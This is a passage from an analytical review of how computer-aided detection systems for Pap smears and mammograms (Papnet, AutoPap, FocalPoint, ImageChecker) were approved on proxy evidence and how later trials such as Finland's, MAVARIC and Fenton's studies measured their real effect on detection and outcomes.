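On about a fifth of the earlier mammograms, each program marked a cancer that the study's radiologists thought worth investigating. A buyer could have seen that finding described as a 77% reduction in missed cancers, a 26% reduction, or earlier detection for about one woman in five.

The ImageChecker's label went through a similar change. According to Beudamed, FDA approved new wording in May 2000 claiming that, for every 100,000 cancers found by screening, that version of the software could lead to early detection of an additional 30,500. In March 2001 the company was publicly quoting a lower figure, up to 20,500, according to AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology hits million mark* (2001). In February 2002 FDA approved a replacement claim of earlier detection of up to 23.4% of screen-detected cancers (95% confidence interval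 19.4% to 27.4%) in women who had had a screening mammogram 9 to 24 months before, according to Beudamed's *Analyzer, Medical Image*.

The new wording lowered the percentage and dropped "additional", which had suggested cancers that nobody would otherwise have found. Limiting the claim to women with a recent earlier mammogram probably mattered more. Researchers can study an earlier miss only if an earlier film exists, and Burhenne had one for only 427 of 1,083 cancers. If that share is typical, 23.4% of the eligible cancers is about 9% of all cancers, or roughly 9,000 per 100,000 instead of 30,500. Some of the other women must have had earlier films that the researchers could not obtain, so the true figure is somewhere between the two.

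FDA's outside advisers looked at this method only once. The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel* reported their endorsement and an estimate by FDA medical officer William Sacks that the device could identify 31–44% more potentially positive mammograms for further review. FDA did not send Second Look or MammoReader to the panel, reasoning that their data substantially duplicated what the panel had already reviewed.

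### Papnet's trial and the doubts about it

Neuromedical Systems submitted results for Papnet from ten laboratories, covering 12,052 samples from 10,003 patients over 18 months, according to The Gray Sheet's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc*. FDA's advisory panel voted unanimously for approval on 7 August 1995. The Spokesman-Review's *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet* reported the vote and the two main results. In a test of 1,247 smears, Papnet detected 517 of the 534 abnormal ones, or 97%. Among 228 women with serious cervical disease, it found 72 whose earlier smears a laboratory had wrongly called negative.

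The 1,247 smears were an enriched test set in which 43% were abnormal, compared with about 4% in ordinary practice, according to figures in FDA's *Points to Consider for Cervical Cytology Devices* (1994). A technologist who finds abnormalities on nearly every second slide has good reason to examine the next one closely. Zahniser warned about this at the 1996 workshop. A catch rate also means little without the number of normal slides the reader flagged, since someone who sends every slide back to the microscope will catch every abnormal one.

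*Significant reduction in the rate of false-negative cervical smears*, by Leopold Koss and ten co-authors, appears to be the study of the 228 women. The researchers took 487 archived smears that ten laboratories had reported as negative, all from women whose biopsies later showed high-grade precancer or invasive cancer. Using Papnet, they found missed abnormalities in 98 of the smears, from 72 women (31.6%). Without the debatable categories of "atypical" cells, the count fell to 44 women (19.3%).

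For most of the 228 women, a second look with Papnet still found nothing. Sampling errors, where no abnormal cell reached the slide, could explain much of that. *Evaluation of Cervical Cytology*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, attributed about two-thirds of all false negatives to such errors.

Koss and colleagues also ran Papnet on 9,666 ordinary negative smears and found definite lesions in 127 (1.3%). They compared this with the laboratories' past performance and concluded that Papnet raised detection of such lesions by 25% and increased the yield of quality-control rechecking 5.1-fold. This historical comparison has the same weakness as the baseline in ROSE-2. People who know they are in a trial reread slides more carefully than they did in past routine rechecks, so part of the 5.1-fold increase comes from that extra care.

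The panel's reservations were mild. It insisted that doctors use Papnet only to check existing diagnoses, and one member, the pathologist Stuart Bentley, said that it would "evolutionize" screening rather than revolutionise it. In March 1996, four months after approval, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee, which advised the government on laboratory rules, asked harder questions. According to its *Summary Report* (1996), members asked the makers of Papnet and AutoPap how they had defined a false negative. In some cases a biopsy had confirmed disease, but more often no biopsy result was available. Some members found the companies' false-negative rates of 20–25% alarming and wanted them linked to patient outcomes. One pointed out that smears with merely atypical cells made up a large part of the total.

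Laurie Mango of Neuromedical Systems told the committee that Papnet had found abnormalities in more than 4.8% of smears that laboratories had reported as normal. If those were the same control smears that Koss and colleagues described, nearly three-quarters of the findings were not definite lesions. Technologists re-examined about 25% of the control slides under the microscope, or roughly 19 slides for every definite lesion.

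Another member asked whether Papnet was more accurate than rereading every negative slide by hand. Mango replied that the company had predicted Papnet's advantage from data on the routine 10% recheck. The member thought the company should not claim superiority until it had made the comparison. Neuromedical Systems was already seeking a stronger claim, with a study of more than 16,000 patients. In October 1996, FDA allowed it to advertise that Papnet would find at least 7.1 times more missed abnormalities than people rereading an equal number of slides by hand, The Gray Sheet reported.

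That ratio is hard to reconcile with other estimates of how many abnormalities laboratories miss. In CDC's example, a laboratory finds 20 abnormal slides on the first reading, and rereading the 980 negative slides by hand finds 5 more, which gives a false-negative rate of 20%. If Papnet found 7.1 times as many, the laboratory would have missed about 35, and its false-negative rate would be 64%. AHRQ's figures (a sensitivity of 51%, with a third of misses due to laboratories) imply a rate of about 24%. Either the manual re-examination in the company's comparison was unusually poor, or biopsy would not have confirmed many of the extra findings.

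When AHRQ reviewed the published studies, it first required that researchers check negative results as well as positive ones, by biopsy or by colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification. One Papnet study met that standard and no AutoPap study did. When AHRQ relaxed the rule and accepted another reading of the slides as the reference standard, the new machines showed significant gains in sensitivity.

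### AutoPap's better comparison

NeoPath answered the question about manual rereading more convincingly. In its evaluation of 12,000 slides, people reread all the negative slides by hand, so the count of misses did not depend on the machine. The company told the laboratory committee that AutoPap had picked out 34% of all the misses and more than half of those involving definite lesions or cancer. That was 3.4 to 5 times what a random tenth of the slides would contain. The other 66% of misses were among slides that nobody would recheck. AHRQ credited the machine with capturing 70–80% of misses at a similar selection rate, which does not fit NeoPath's own result.

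After the panel's 1996 vote against AutoPap as a first reader, NeoPath ran a prospective study of more than 25,000 slides at five laboratories, using the machine as it would work in practice. CancerNetwork's *FDA approves NeoPath's AutoPap primary Pap smear screening* reported that AutoPap reduced both false negatives and false positives compared with current practice. The panel then voted 8–0 in favour, with conditions. Of the approval studies described here, this study came closest to testing the decision that the machine would change.

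### What each proxy leaves untested

All of these studies used proxy measures in place of benefit to patients, and each one leaves a particular step unproven:

| Proxy measure | Example | Untested step |
|---|---|---|
| The software marks cancers that radiologists have already found | Second Look marked 791 of 930, or 85% | Whether it marks the ones that they miss |
| The software marks cancers on earlier films | ImageChecker marked 89 of 115 misses | Whether a radiologist who sees the mark orders tests |
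| Panel votes stand in for prompted decisions | Second Look's 80.3 expected work-ups | Whether clinicians act as a panel does |
| The number of work-ups before and after the marks | 657 and 677 in ROSE-2 | Whether the extra women have cancer, and whether the first reading was an ordinary one |
| Abnormal smears caught in an enriched test set | Papnet caught 517 of 534 | Whether technologists do as well when few slides are abnormal |
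| Abnormal cells on smears reported as negative | Papnet found lesions in 127 of 9,666 | Whether a biopsy would show CIN2+, and whether a human rereader would have found as many |
| Misses among the slides selected for rechecking | AutoPap selected 34% | Whether the person who rechecks them recognises the disease |
| Cancers found earlier | Up to 23.4% on the ImageChecker's 2002 label | Whether earlier treatment improves the outcome |

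Finding more lesions does not necessarily save more lives. Screening saves lives because early treatment helps on average, but the extra lesions a machine finds may not be typical. At the 1996 workshop, David Garner of Oncometrics Imaging estimated that for every woman with a truly precancerous cervical lesion, at least 30 received treatment. A machine that finds more abnormal cells of every kind could mostly increase the number of women treated unnecessarily.

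### Why FDA accepted proxies

In its 1994 guidance on Pap smear devices, the FDA ranked the possible endpoints by strength of evidence. Clinical outcome came first, as the gold standard, followed by biopsy and then colposcopy. The FDA also accepted a weaker surrogate, which was careful rereading of slides by people who did not know the machine's result. It noted that outcomes take years of follow-up and that nobody can biopsy large numbers of women whose smears look normal.

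AHRQ put an American woman's lifetime risk of dying of cervical cancer at 0.27%. Over about 70 years, that is roughly four deaths a year per 100,000 women, so a trial that measured deaths would have needed an enormous number of women.

Breast cancer is more common, but the gain to be measured was small. Software that finds 88 of every 100 cancers instead of 80 would raise detection from 4.0 to 4.4 cancers per 1,000 women. A trial that assigned women to readings with or without the software would need around 400,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Requiring such a large trial before the first sale would have been unreasonable.

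There were cheaper options between that and what FDA accepted. A sequential study of 50,000 women would have been expected to find about 20 extra cancers, enough to show whether radiologists were acting on correct marks, though its baseline would have had the same weakness. AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology highlights journal study* (2000) reported that the ImageChecker study drew its cancers from nearly 300,000 mammograms, so the number needed was no obstacle.

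FDA could also have asked for such a study after approval, when facilities were using the software on their own patients. According to Beudamed, it approved a protocol for a post-approval study of the ImageChecker in February 1999. This appears to conflict with its 2020 statement that it had never required data from clinical use for these devices, unless the statement refers only to studies ordered under its separate surveillance powers.

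## What happened in cervical screening

Once Papnet was on sale, researchers could test it on the job laboratories would buy it for, rechecking routine smears that their own staff had called negative. In *PAPNET-Assisted Rescreening of Cervical Smears* (1998), O'Leary, Tellado and colleagues did this at the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology in Washington with 5,478 smears from Air Force clinics. Readers using Papnet sent 1,614 of them (29%) back to the microscope. A panel of three cytotechnologists and three pathologists reclassified six of the 5,478, or one in 913. All six had only atypical cells, though one of the women later proved to have a low-grade lesion, a mild abnormality that often goes away by itself.

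Most of the slides that went back to the microscope did so because Papnet's images showed no cells from inside the cervical canal, not because they showed suspicious cells. This was the reason for 1,166 of the 1,614 slides, according to Chang and Blank, who reviewed the study for the cancer information site OncoLink. A smear without cells from the canal may have missed the area where most cervical cancers start. In 22% of the 1,166, the cells were on the slide but Papnet had not displayed them.

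*Automated Pap Smear Screening May Be Cost-Prohibitive* (1998), a JAMA news summary, put the cost of each abnormality found with Papnet at $33,781, against $1,065 for manual rescreening. The Papnet figure is the top of a range that starts at $5,825, still more than five times the manual cost. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Papnet, because the smears had already passed an initial and a random screening, and a human recheck may have removed some of the easier misses. But six slides in 5,478 is a poor yield at almost any price. *Studies show mixed results for Papnet* (1998) reported that O'Leary and colleagues thought it would be much more cost-effective to screen more women, especially those who had never had a smear.

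Brotzman, Kretzchmar and colleagues (1999) described a similar experience at a community hospital in *Costs and outcomes of PAPNET secondary screening technology for cervical cytologic evaluation*. They rechecked 1,200 negative smears with Papnet and found eight with atypical cells and none with a definite lesion. The hospital's ordinary 10% recheck changed diagnoses at about the same rate. Papnet results took 13.9 days on average, compared with 3.9 days for manual review.

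### The better result from Sydney

Papnet did better at a large private laboratory in Sydney, which used it to recheck every negative smear for eight months of 1995. The laboratory reclassified 266 of 54,658 smears as abnormal, according to *Evaluation of the PAPNET system in a general pathology service* (Farnsworth, Chambers and Goldschmidt, 1996). Seventeen of the 266 were high-grade, which roughly corresponds to CIN2+. Biopsies confirmed 15 of the 17 and found seven more high-grade lesions among women whose rechecked smears had looked less serious. The first reading had therefore missed serious precancer in 22 women, and probably in more, because follow-up was incomplete.

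| Study | Negative smears rechecked | Reclassified as abnormal | Definite lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koss and colleagues | 9,666 | No comparable figure | 127 (1.3%) |
| Farnsworth and colleagues | 54,658 | 266 (0.49%) | 234 (0.43%) |
| Brotzman and colleagues | 1,200 | 8 (0.67%) | 0 |
| O'Leary and colleagues | 5,478 | 6 (0.11%) | 0 |

The rate of definite lesions in routine use was at most a third of what Koss and colleagues had found in the manufacturer's ten laboratories. In Sydney, Papnet increased the number of abnormal smears detected by 7%, compared with the company's claim of up to 30%.

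The Sydney study did not compare Papnet with a second human reading of the same slides, so nobody knows how many of the 22 women a careful second reader would have found. It also tested Papnet on 1,022 smears that people had already called abnormal. Cytologists using Papnet caught all 122 high-grade lesions and both cancers, but called 112 of the 898 milder abnormalities normal. Some of those 112 may have been false alarms in the original human reading. Individual cytologists sent between 10% and 90% of cases back to the microscope for a limited check, so a laboratory's results with Papnet depended heavily on who used it.

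### Papnet as the first reader

Researchers in Britain and Australia also tried Papnet in place of the first manual reading, a use that the FDA had not approved. In the British trial, PRISMATIC, laboratories read 21,700 smears with and without Papnet. *Assessment of automated primary screening on PAPNET of cervical smears* (Bosanquet et al., 1999) reported a sensitivity of 82% with Papnet and 83% without it, and average times of 3.9 and 10.4 minutes per smear. The reference standard was an independent review of the slides, not biopsy, and the reviewers saw mostly slides reported as abnormal.

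The Australian trial had the same result on accuracy. *A randomized crossover trial of PAPNET for primary cervical screening* (Irwig, Macaskill and colleagues, 2004) compared the two methods on 21,747 smears. Papnet found four more true positives and produced two more false positives. Its sensitivity was 1.3 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.8 points lower to 8.4 points higher.

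These are respectable results for a machine that saved more than half the reading time, but the PRISMATIC paper appeared too late, on 24 April 1999, four weeks after Papnet's maker announced its bankruptcy. A week later, Kmietowicz (1999) reported in *Computer system boosts accuracy of cervical testing* that British laboratories could have the system by the end of the year.

### The Finnish trial

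Finland ran the only one of these trials large enough to count cancers. Its national programme invites women aged 30 to 60 for a smear every five years. From 1999, as it drew up the invitations, the programme randomly assigned a third of the women in the participating areas to automation-assisted reading with Papnet and the rest to conventional reading (Anttila, Hakama and colleagues, 2006, *Alternative technologies in cervical cancer screening*). Everything else about the women's care stayed the same, and the researchers could look up later cancers in the national cancer registry.

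*A randomised public-health trial on automation-assisted screening for cervical cancer in Finland* (Nieminen, Kotaniemi and colleagues, 2005) reported the first results, from 471,297 invitations. Among 330,445 smears there were 1,291 confirmed abnormalities, at similar rates with and without automation. After 777,144 women had been invited, *Randomized evaluation trial on automation-assisted screening for cervical cancer* (Nieminen, Kotaniemi-Talonen and colleagues, 2007) reported a small advantage for automation, with confirmed precancers found 11% more often (relative risk 1.11, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.21). The 2007 paper noted that non-randomised studies had reported larger differences.

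*Cervical cancer patterns with automation-assisted and conventional cytological screening* (Anttila, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2010) reports on 503,391 of the invited women, followed for an average of 6.3 years. The relative risk of cervical cancer with automation-assisted screening, compared with conventional screening, was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.29). Among women whose smear had been negative, where better reading should have had the clearest effect, it was 1.08 (0.76 to 1.51).

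### How more precancer can leave cancer unchanged

An 11% increase in precancers detected is small in absolute terms. The programme was finding about 4 confirmed abnormalities per 1,000 women, so 11% more is about one extra case for every 2,300 women screened.

Many of those extra women would never have had cancer. Precancerous lesions often regress, and smears disproportionately miss the less dangerous ones. Estimates that Anttila and colleagues collected in 2006 suggest that a single smear misses 30–70% of all precancerous lesions but catches 80–90% of those that would become invasive within a few years. A machine that detects more precancerous lesions may therefore catch few additional ones that would soon become invasive.

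Repeat screening also gives a missed lesion a second chance of detection, since a precancer lasts 10 to 12 years on average and Finland invites women every five. American modelling is consistent with this. Relias Media's *Pap tests don't work as well as many believe* reported a review estimating that the new technologies improved detection by roughly 60%. With annual screening, that would mean about four more cancers detected per 100,000 women over a lifetime.

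The largest group of preventable cancers occurs among women who are not screened. About 30% of the invited Finnish women did not attend. Women with a negative smear had about a quarter of the cancer risk of unscreened women (relative risk 0.26). Some of that gap must reflect other differences between women who attend and women who don't, but it is far larger than any gain that reading the slides better could produce.

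The Finnish trial leaves open whether automation affected cancer rates, because its interval is compatible with anything from 24% fewer cancers to 29% more. Judging from the interval's width, the trial recorded roughly 250 cancers, and detecting a 10% reduction reliably would have taken about 3,000. Follow-up was also shorter than the average duration of a precancer, so some cancers that Papnet prevented would have appeared only after the study ended. Anttila and colleagues acknowledged that they could not exclude small differences. The trial does make a large benefit unlikely, although the figures from the time of approval had seemed to suggest one.

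### MAVARIC and the machines that came next

Laboratories could no longer buy Papnet by the time the evidence on it was available. In *Cervical screening programmes*, Willis, Barton and colleagues (2005) reviewed the research for the British health service and thought the findings were most compatible with automation being as accurate as manual reading. But none of the studies covered the one automated system still on sale in 2002, a version of AutoPap, so the reviewers advised against adoption until that version had been tested.

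*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) reports a Manchester trial of the ThinPrep Imaging System and FocalPoint GS, the two machines that guide a reader to selected fields. The trial used 73,266 samples collected between 2006 and 2009. The researchers randomly assigned about two-thirds of them to be read both manually and with a machine, by staff who did not know which manually read slides were also going through a machine. If either reading was abnormal enough, the woman went for colposcopy, so a biopsy could settle many of the disagreements. Most earlier studies had left these to other slide readers.

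Manual reading detected more CIN2+ than automation-assisted reading. Of 687 women with CIN2+, both methods detected about 570, manual reading alone detected 83, and automation-assisted reading alone detected 31. Automation was therefore 8% less sensitive in relative terms. If manual reading finds 79% of all CIN2+, as the researchers assumed, the loss is 6.3 percentage points, which exceeds the 5-point limit they had set in advance. Automation was also 5% less sensitive for the more serious CIN3+. Its specificity was 0.6% higher, which the researchers considered clinically unimportant.

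When the researchers reviewed the slides on which the two methods disagreed, they found that the machine had usually selected fields containing abnormal cells, but the reader had not recognised them. In only about a quarter of cases did the selected fields contain no abnormality. Sometimes the cells lay at the edge of the field. A reader moving the slide by hand overlaps one field with the next, and would have seen those cells again nearer the centre. Staff also found guided reading monotonous, and Kitchener and colleagues suspected that this made them less vigilant. Inexperience did not explain the disagreements, which were spread evenly over the three years.

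The most reliable part of either system was FocalPoint's "no further review" category, which involved no reader. It contained 22% of FocalPoint's slides but only 3.1% of the CIN2+ that the trial detected. For routine screening samples the share was below 1%. These were the easiest slides, so the machine was not outperforming people at the same task. The researchers recommended against guided reading but thought this function deserved further consideration.

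Automation saved time, but the gain was smaller when more of the laboratory's work was counted. In timed observations, staff read slides three to four times as fast with the machines. In a survey of real workloads, the rate rose from eight or nine slides an hour to 19 or 20. Over a whole working day, which also included the rapid second look that English laboratories give every negative slide, productivity rose by 60–80%. Most of the money saved went on the equipment, and the cost per CIN2+ detected was almost the same: £2,892 with automation and £2,838 without. Bengtsson and Malm (2014), in *Screening for Cervical Cancer Using Automated Analysis of PAP-Smears*, also concluded that commercial systems had had little effect on screening costs.

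MAVARIC took place in a single laboratory. A Scottish trial of the ThinPrep system in six laboratories was more favourable to automation. Researchers randomly allocated around 110,000 samples to automated or manual reading, and readers reported high-grade abnormalities in 1.45% of automated slides and 1.38% of manual ones. The researchers judged automation safe and more efficient. However, they counted abnormal slides rather than confirmed disease, and no slide was read both ways, so MAVARIC is the better guide to accuracy.

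### Kaiser, and how good the laboratory already was

Some laboratories were happy with their machines. Gene Pawlick, who directed Kaiser's regional laboratories in northern California, told Titus that FocalPoint had found 53 additional high-grade lesions in one year, and that archiving about a fifth of the slides unread had been "a godsend" during a shortage of cytotechnologists. His account of the archiving is consistent with what MAVARIC later found. The 53 lesions are harder to interpret because he didn't give the number of slides or compare the result with equally careful rereading by hand.

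Other favourable reports have the same weakness. Kitchener and colleagues list five non-randomised comparisons in which laboratories using the ThinPrep Imaging System reported between 20% and 70% more high-grade smears than with manual reading. Such comparisons also pick up changes in the women screened, the staff and the attention that comes with a new machine. The randomised Finnish trial found 11% more precancers, while MAVARIC, which compared readings of the same slides, found 8% fewer.

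Study design probably isn't the whole explanation, because the benefit of rechecking slides can also vary with how many abnormal ones a laboratory misses. If a laboratory misses a share *f* of the abnormal slides it receives and a recheck finds half of those, the number of abnormal slides found rises by 0.5*f*/(1 − *f*). At CDC's practical minimum of 5%, the gain is under 3%. At the 20% that CDC treated as a warning sign, it is 12.5%, and in a very bad laboratory that misses 40%, it is 33%.

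The pathologists Titus interviewed thought that laboratories with large increases in detection were not reporting them. David Wilbur of Massachusetts General said a huge increase would make him worry about how many smears the laboratory had misread before, and he expected the big commercial laboratories to keep quiet for fear of lawsuits. Marshall Austin of Magee-Womens Hospital in Pittsburgh had heard of dramatic increases at laboratories that used to press their staff to read more slides, and those laboratories were reluctant to discuss them. If they are right, the published evidence comes mainly from laboratories that had the least room to improve.

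Reading speeds give some support to this. Cytologists in Sydney read 42 slides a day by hand on average. Those in Manchester read eight or nine an hour, which comes to about the same daily total under English guidance limiting microscope work to five hours a day. The busy North Hollywood laboratory of the 1980s expected 80 to 100 slides a day. A machine that directs attention to the worst 22 fields could plausibly help a reader rushing through 100 slides and hinder one with time to examine each slide in full.

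### How HPV testing changed the question

Meanwhile, screening programmes began to replace the smear as the first test. Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes virtually all cervical cancers, and a laboratory can test a sample for the virus without anyone examining the cells. Women who test negative for HPV have a lower risk of later cancer than women with a normal smear. In a Swedish randomised trial, women with a negative HPV test developed 1.3 cervical cancers per 100,000 person-years, against 9.1 among women with normal cytology, according to Enesco in *HPV Screening Superior to Cytology for Cervical Cancer Prevention*. Canfell and colleagues reported that HPV testing was also better than Pap smears at identifying precancer in the Australian Compass trial.

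HPV testing is less good at identifying who needs treatment, because most infections clear up. In Finland, *Routine cervical screening with primary HPV testing and cytology triage protocol* reported a specificity of about 92% for the HPV test alone. Reading the smears of the HPV-positive women raised it to around 99%, close to conventional screening, so cytology is still used as a second step. Since nearly all screened women are healthy, a specificity of 92% also means that roughly nine in ten smears need no reading, whereas FocalPoint could set aside a quarter at most.

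Computer-assisted smear reading now has a smaller role, as a second step after an HPV test. Abnormal slides are much more common among HPV-positive women, so finding a rare abnormal slide matters less than judging which of many are dangerous. MAVARIC's readers failed most often at that judgement. Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Computer-Assisted Cytology*, modelled 198 scenarios for this second step in the Netherlands. They described computer-assisted reading as equal to manual reading overall, though results varied between studies. Balachandra, Emery and Liu (2025), in *Cervical Cancer Prevention in the Digital Era*, still describe current systems as semi-automated, even as newer learning algorithms arrive. To show a benefit, those algorithms would have to sort HPV-positive women better than a cytotechnologist does, which trials on unselected smears cannot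 show.

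## What happened in mammography

The first large test of the ImageChecker in an ordinary clinic went well. At a breast centre in Plano, Texas, one of two experienced radiologists read each of 12,860 women's mammograms, recorded a judgement, and then looked again at the places the software had marked. They found 41 cancers before seeing the marks and eight more afterwards, all at an early stage, a gain of 20%, according to Oncology NEWS International's *Use of CAD Increases the Early Detection of Breast Cancer by 20%*. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, which meant recalling about 154 more women. About one in 19 of these women had cancer, a similar proportion to that among the women the radiologists had recalled unaided. Timothy Freer, the centre's director, and M. J. Ulissey published the study in 2001.

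With only eight extra cancers, the true gain could be anywhere from about 8% to 38%. This was also a sequential reading study with the same weakness as ROSE-2, because the baseline of 41 came from radiologists who knew they would see the marks afterward.

Later sequential studies mostly found smaller gains. Morton and colleagues reported in *Screening mammograms* (2006) that the marks added eight cancers to the 105 that radiologists had found unaided in 21,349 mammograms, an increase of 7.6%. The radiology news site AuntMinnie (2011) reported that Robert Nishikawa, a medical physicist at the University of Chicago, pooled seven large sequential studies and found increases of 9.3% in cancers detected and 12.4% in recalls.

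In 2004, David Gur and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh published a before-and-after study comparing 56,432 mammograms that 24 radiologists read without the software with 59,139 that they read with it. The radiologists found 3.49 cancers per 1,000 mammograms without the software and 3.55 with it, a gain of 1.7%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 11% fewer cancers to 19% more, so the results were compatible with a gain of about 10%, but the 20% gain that Freer and Ulissey reported was just outside the interval.

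The recall rate in Pittsburgh was 11.4% in both periods, even though software used as labelled can only add recalls. Either the software's marks led to almost no recalls, or radiologists recalled fewer women on their first reading and the marks made up the difference. Gur's team had only the final decisions, so they couldn't tell which.

### Fenton's first study

The result that alarmed radiologists came in April 2007. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002, and linked them to cancer registries to see which women developed breast cancer within a year. Seven of the facilities had begun using the ImageChecker during that time. Ridley (2007), in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, covered the findings and the reaction to them. At those seven facilities, the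 figures changed as follows:

| | Before the software | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| of which invasive | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| of which DCIS | 1.17 | 1.57 |

Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) consists of abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, and some cases would never become dangerous. Invasive cancer has grown out of the ducts into the surrounding tissue.

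With the software, radiologists recalled 31 more women and found 0.05 more cancers for every 1,000 women screened. The biopsy rate rose by 19.7%. Fenton's study also measured overall accuracy at all 43 facilities as the probability that a radiologist rates a mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than one without. That probability was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it.

The study provides much stronger evidence on false alarms than on cancer detection. Radiologists read 31,186 mammograms with the software, nearly all from healthy women, so the three-point drop in specificity is very unlikely to be due to chance. But only about 130 cancers were detected in those mammograms. A 10% gain would have added about 12, and a count of about 130 often varies that much by chance. Fenton's team calculated that reliably measuring the software's effect on sensitivity would take about 750,000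 mammograms, half of them read with the software.

The same caution applies to the estimate that the software led to 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found. This estimate seems to rest on the rise in sensitivity from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could have been due to chance. The detection rates in the table would give more than 600 recalls per additional cancer.

### The first round of replies

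Some objections to Fenton's study concerned who was in it. Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist in Rochester, New York, told Ridley that the radiologists who used the software were less experienced and still learning to respond to the marks. Andy Smith of Hologic, which by then owned the ImageChecker's maker, said the two groups of women differed too much to compare. Both were right that the facilities that adopted the software differed from those that did not. Radiologists with under ten years' experience read about 30% of mammograms at the adopting facilities before the software arrived, and 17% at the others. But the share at the adopting facilities barely changed afterwards, so it cannot explain why their specificity fell.

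Fenton's team checked whether a learning curve could explain the results. The seven facilities had used the software for 18 months on average, and leaving out the first three months at each made no substantive difference. The team also looked for signs that the effects faded with time and found none.

The age of the software was a better objection, since the data ended in 2002 and the manufacturer kept revising its product.

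Other critics thought Fenton had measured the wrong thing. Tommy Cupples, a radiologist in South Carolina who had studied CAD himself, argued that a study could not measure clinical benefit without data on tumour size and stage. Stephen Feig of the University of California, Irvine, pointed to DCIS, whose share of detected cancers had risen from 28.1% to 37.4%. He saw this as a shift towards earlier diagnosis and said most DCIS found by mammography would progress. Fenton replied that many of these lesions may grow so slowly that they would never cause the woman problems, or that ordinary mammography would find them later at an early invasive stage.

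Carl D'Orsi, a co-author of the study who had a financial interest in the ImageChecker's maker, blamed the fall in accuracy on false marks. He advised radiologists to use the marks as the label directs.

A year later Matthew Gromet of Charlotte Radiology, a large practice in North Carolina, published a study of 231,221 mammograms that supporters of CAD treated as a rebuttal. It compared a single reader, a single reader with CAD, and two readers (AuntMinnie, *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, 2008). CAD raised sensitivity by 9% over a single reader, with a small rise in recalls.

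That gain is probably overestimated. When two people read each mammogram, the second finds some cancers that the first missed, which lowers the first reader's measured sensitivity. When one person reads with CAD, no second reader finds the cancers that person missed. The reader with CAD therefore appears more sensitive than the first reader without it, even if both are equally good.

### A larger study with the same answer

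Fenton's second study, published in July 2011, covered more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women at 90 facilities in seven states between 1998 and 2006. Twenty-five of the facilities adopted CAD and used it for an average of 27.5 months. According to NEJM Clinician, 7,722 of the women had breast cancer within a year of screening, and radiologists had used CAD on 1,013 of them, more than six times as many as in the 2007 study.

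At the facilities that adopted the software, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, and sensitivity did not change. The drop in specificity meant about five more recalls per 1,000 healthy women, compared with 30 in the earlier study.

Even those five may not all be due to the software, because screening across the United States was changing in the same years. AuntMinnie (2010) reported from an analysis of 2.5 million mammograms that specificity fell from 93.6% to 91.7% between 1996 and 2004, while sensitivity rose from 71.4% to 83.8%. Specificity therefore fell about half a point every two years, as much as it fell at the adopting facilities over a similar time, but far too slowly to explain the three-point drop in the 2007 study. The national rise in sensitivity, however, was fast enough to account for the gain at those seven facilities without the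 software.

Yee collected the reactions in *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*. Michael Linver, a radiologist in New Mexico, said that Fenton was looking at old data and that the technology had since improved greatly. Bonnie Rush, a breast imaging consultant, made a similar point about film, and suspected that some radiologists looked at the marks before the images. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh took the study as a warning that radiologists might be getting complacent. According to Diagnostic Imaging, Fenton's team also thought that radiologists might follow the instructions less strictly in practice than in trials.

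### Why earlier detection raises the count only once

Nishikawa had a more fundamental objection, which applied to any before-and-after study, however large or modern. Suppose the software helps radiologists find cancers a year earlier. The number they find goes up when they start using it, but the women diagnosed early are then missing from the next year's count.

Suppose that four new cancers per 1,000 women become visible each year, that radiologists miss 0.8 per 1,000 at each screen and find them a year later, and that the software halves the number missed:

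| Per 1,000 women | New cancers | Missed the year before | Total present | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each year before the software | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| First year with the software | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Second and later years | 4.0 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

Detection rises by 10% in the first year, to 4.4 per 1,000, and then returns to 4.0. Every year the software still lets 0.4 women per 1,000 learn of their cancer a year sooner, but the detection rate no longer reflects this. A study averaging over the first 18 months of use would measure a gain of about 7%, and one averaging over four years would measure 2.5%. This fits the pattern Nishikawa reported, in which the before-and-after studies had an average gain below 2% and the sequential studies found several times as much.

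He concluded that researchers should exclude before-and-after studies when judging CAD, and that anyone who ran one should look at the size and stage of the cancers. He also objected that the pooled analysis in *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) mixed the two designs. Across the ten studies in that analysis, CAD had no significant effect on cancer detection (95% confidence interval for the ratio 0.96 to 1.13) but increased recalls (1.09 to 1.12).

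Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, extended the objection to sensitivity. These studies count a cancer as missed only if it is found within about a year of a normal mammogram. A cancer that a radiologist overlooks and then finds at the next routine screen is often not counted as missed. In Levman's example, a centre finds 800 cancers a year and another 200 appear after normal mammograms, giving a sensitivity of 800/1,000, or 80%. The software then finds 100 more cancers that would otherwise have waited for the next screen. Measured sensitivity rises only to 900/1,100, or 81.8%, although the centre finds 12.5% more cancers.

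Levman's arithmetic is right, but Levman concedes a lot by assuming that the software finds none of the 200 interval cancers, which include the fast-growing ones. The defence works only if all the software's extra detections are cancers that the next mammogram would have caught anyway. If the software also found some of the 200, measured sensitivity would rise, as its makers hoped.

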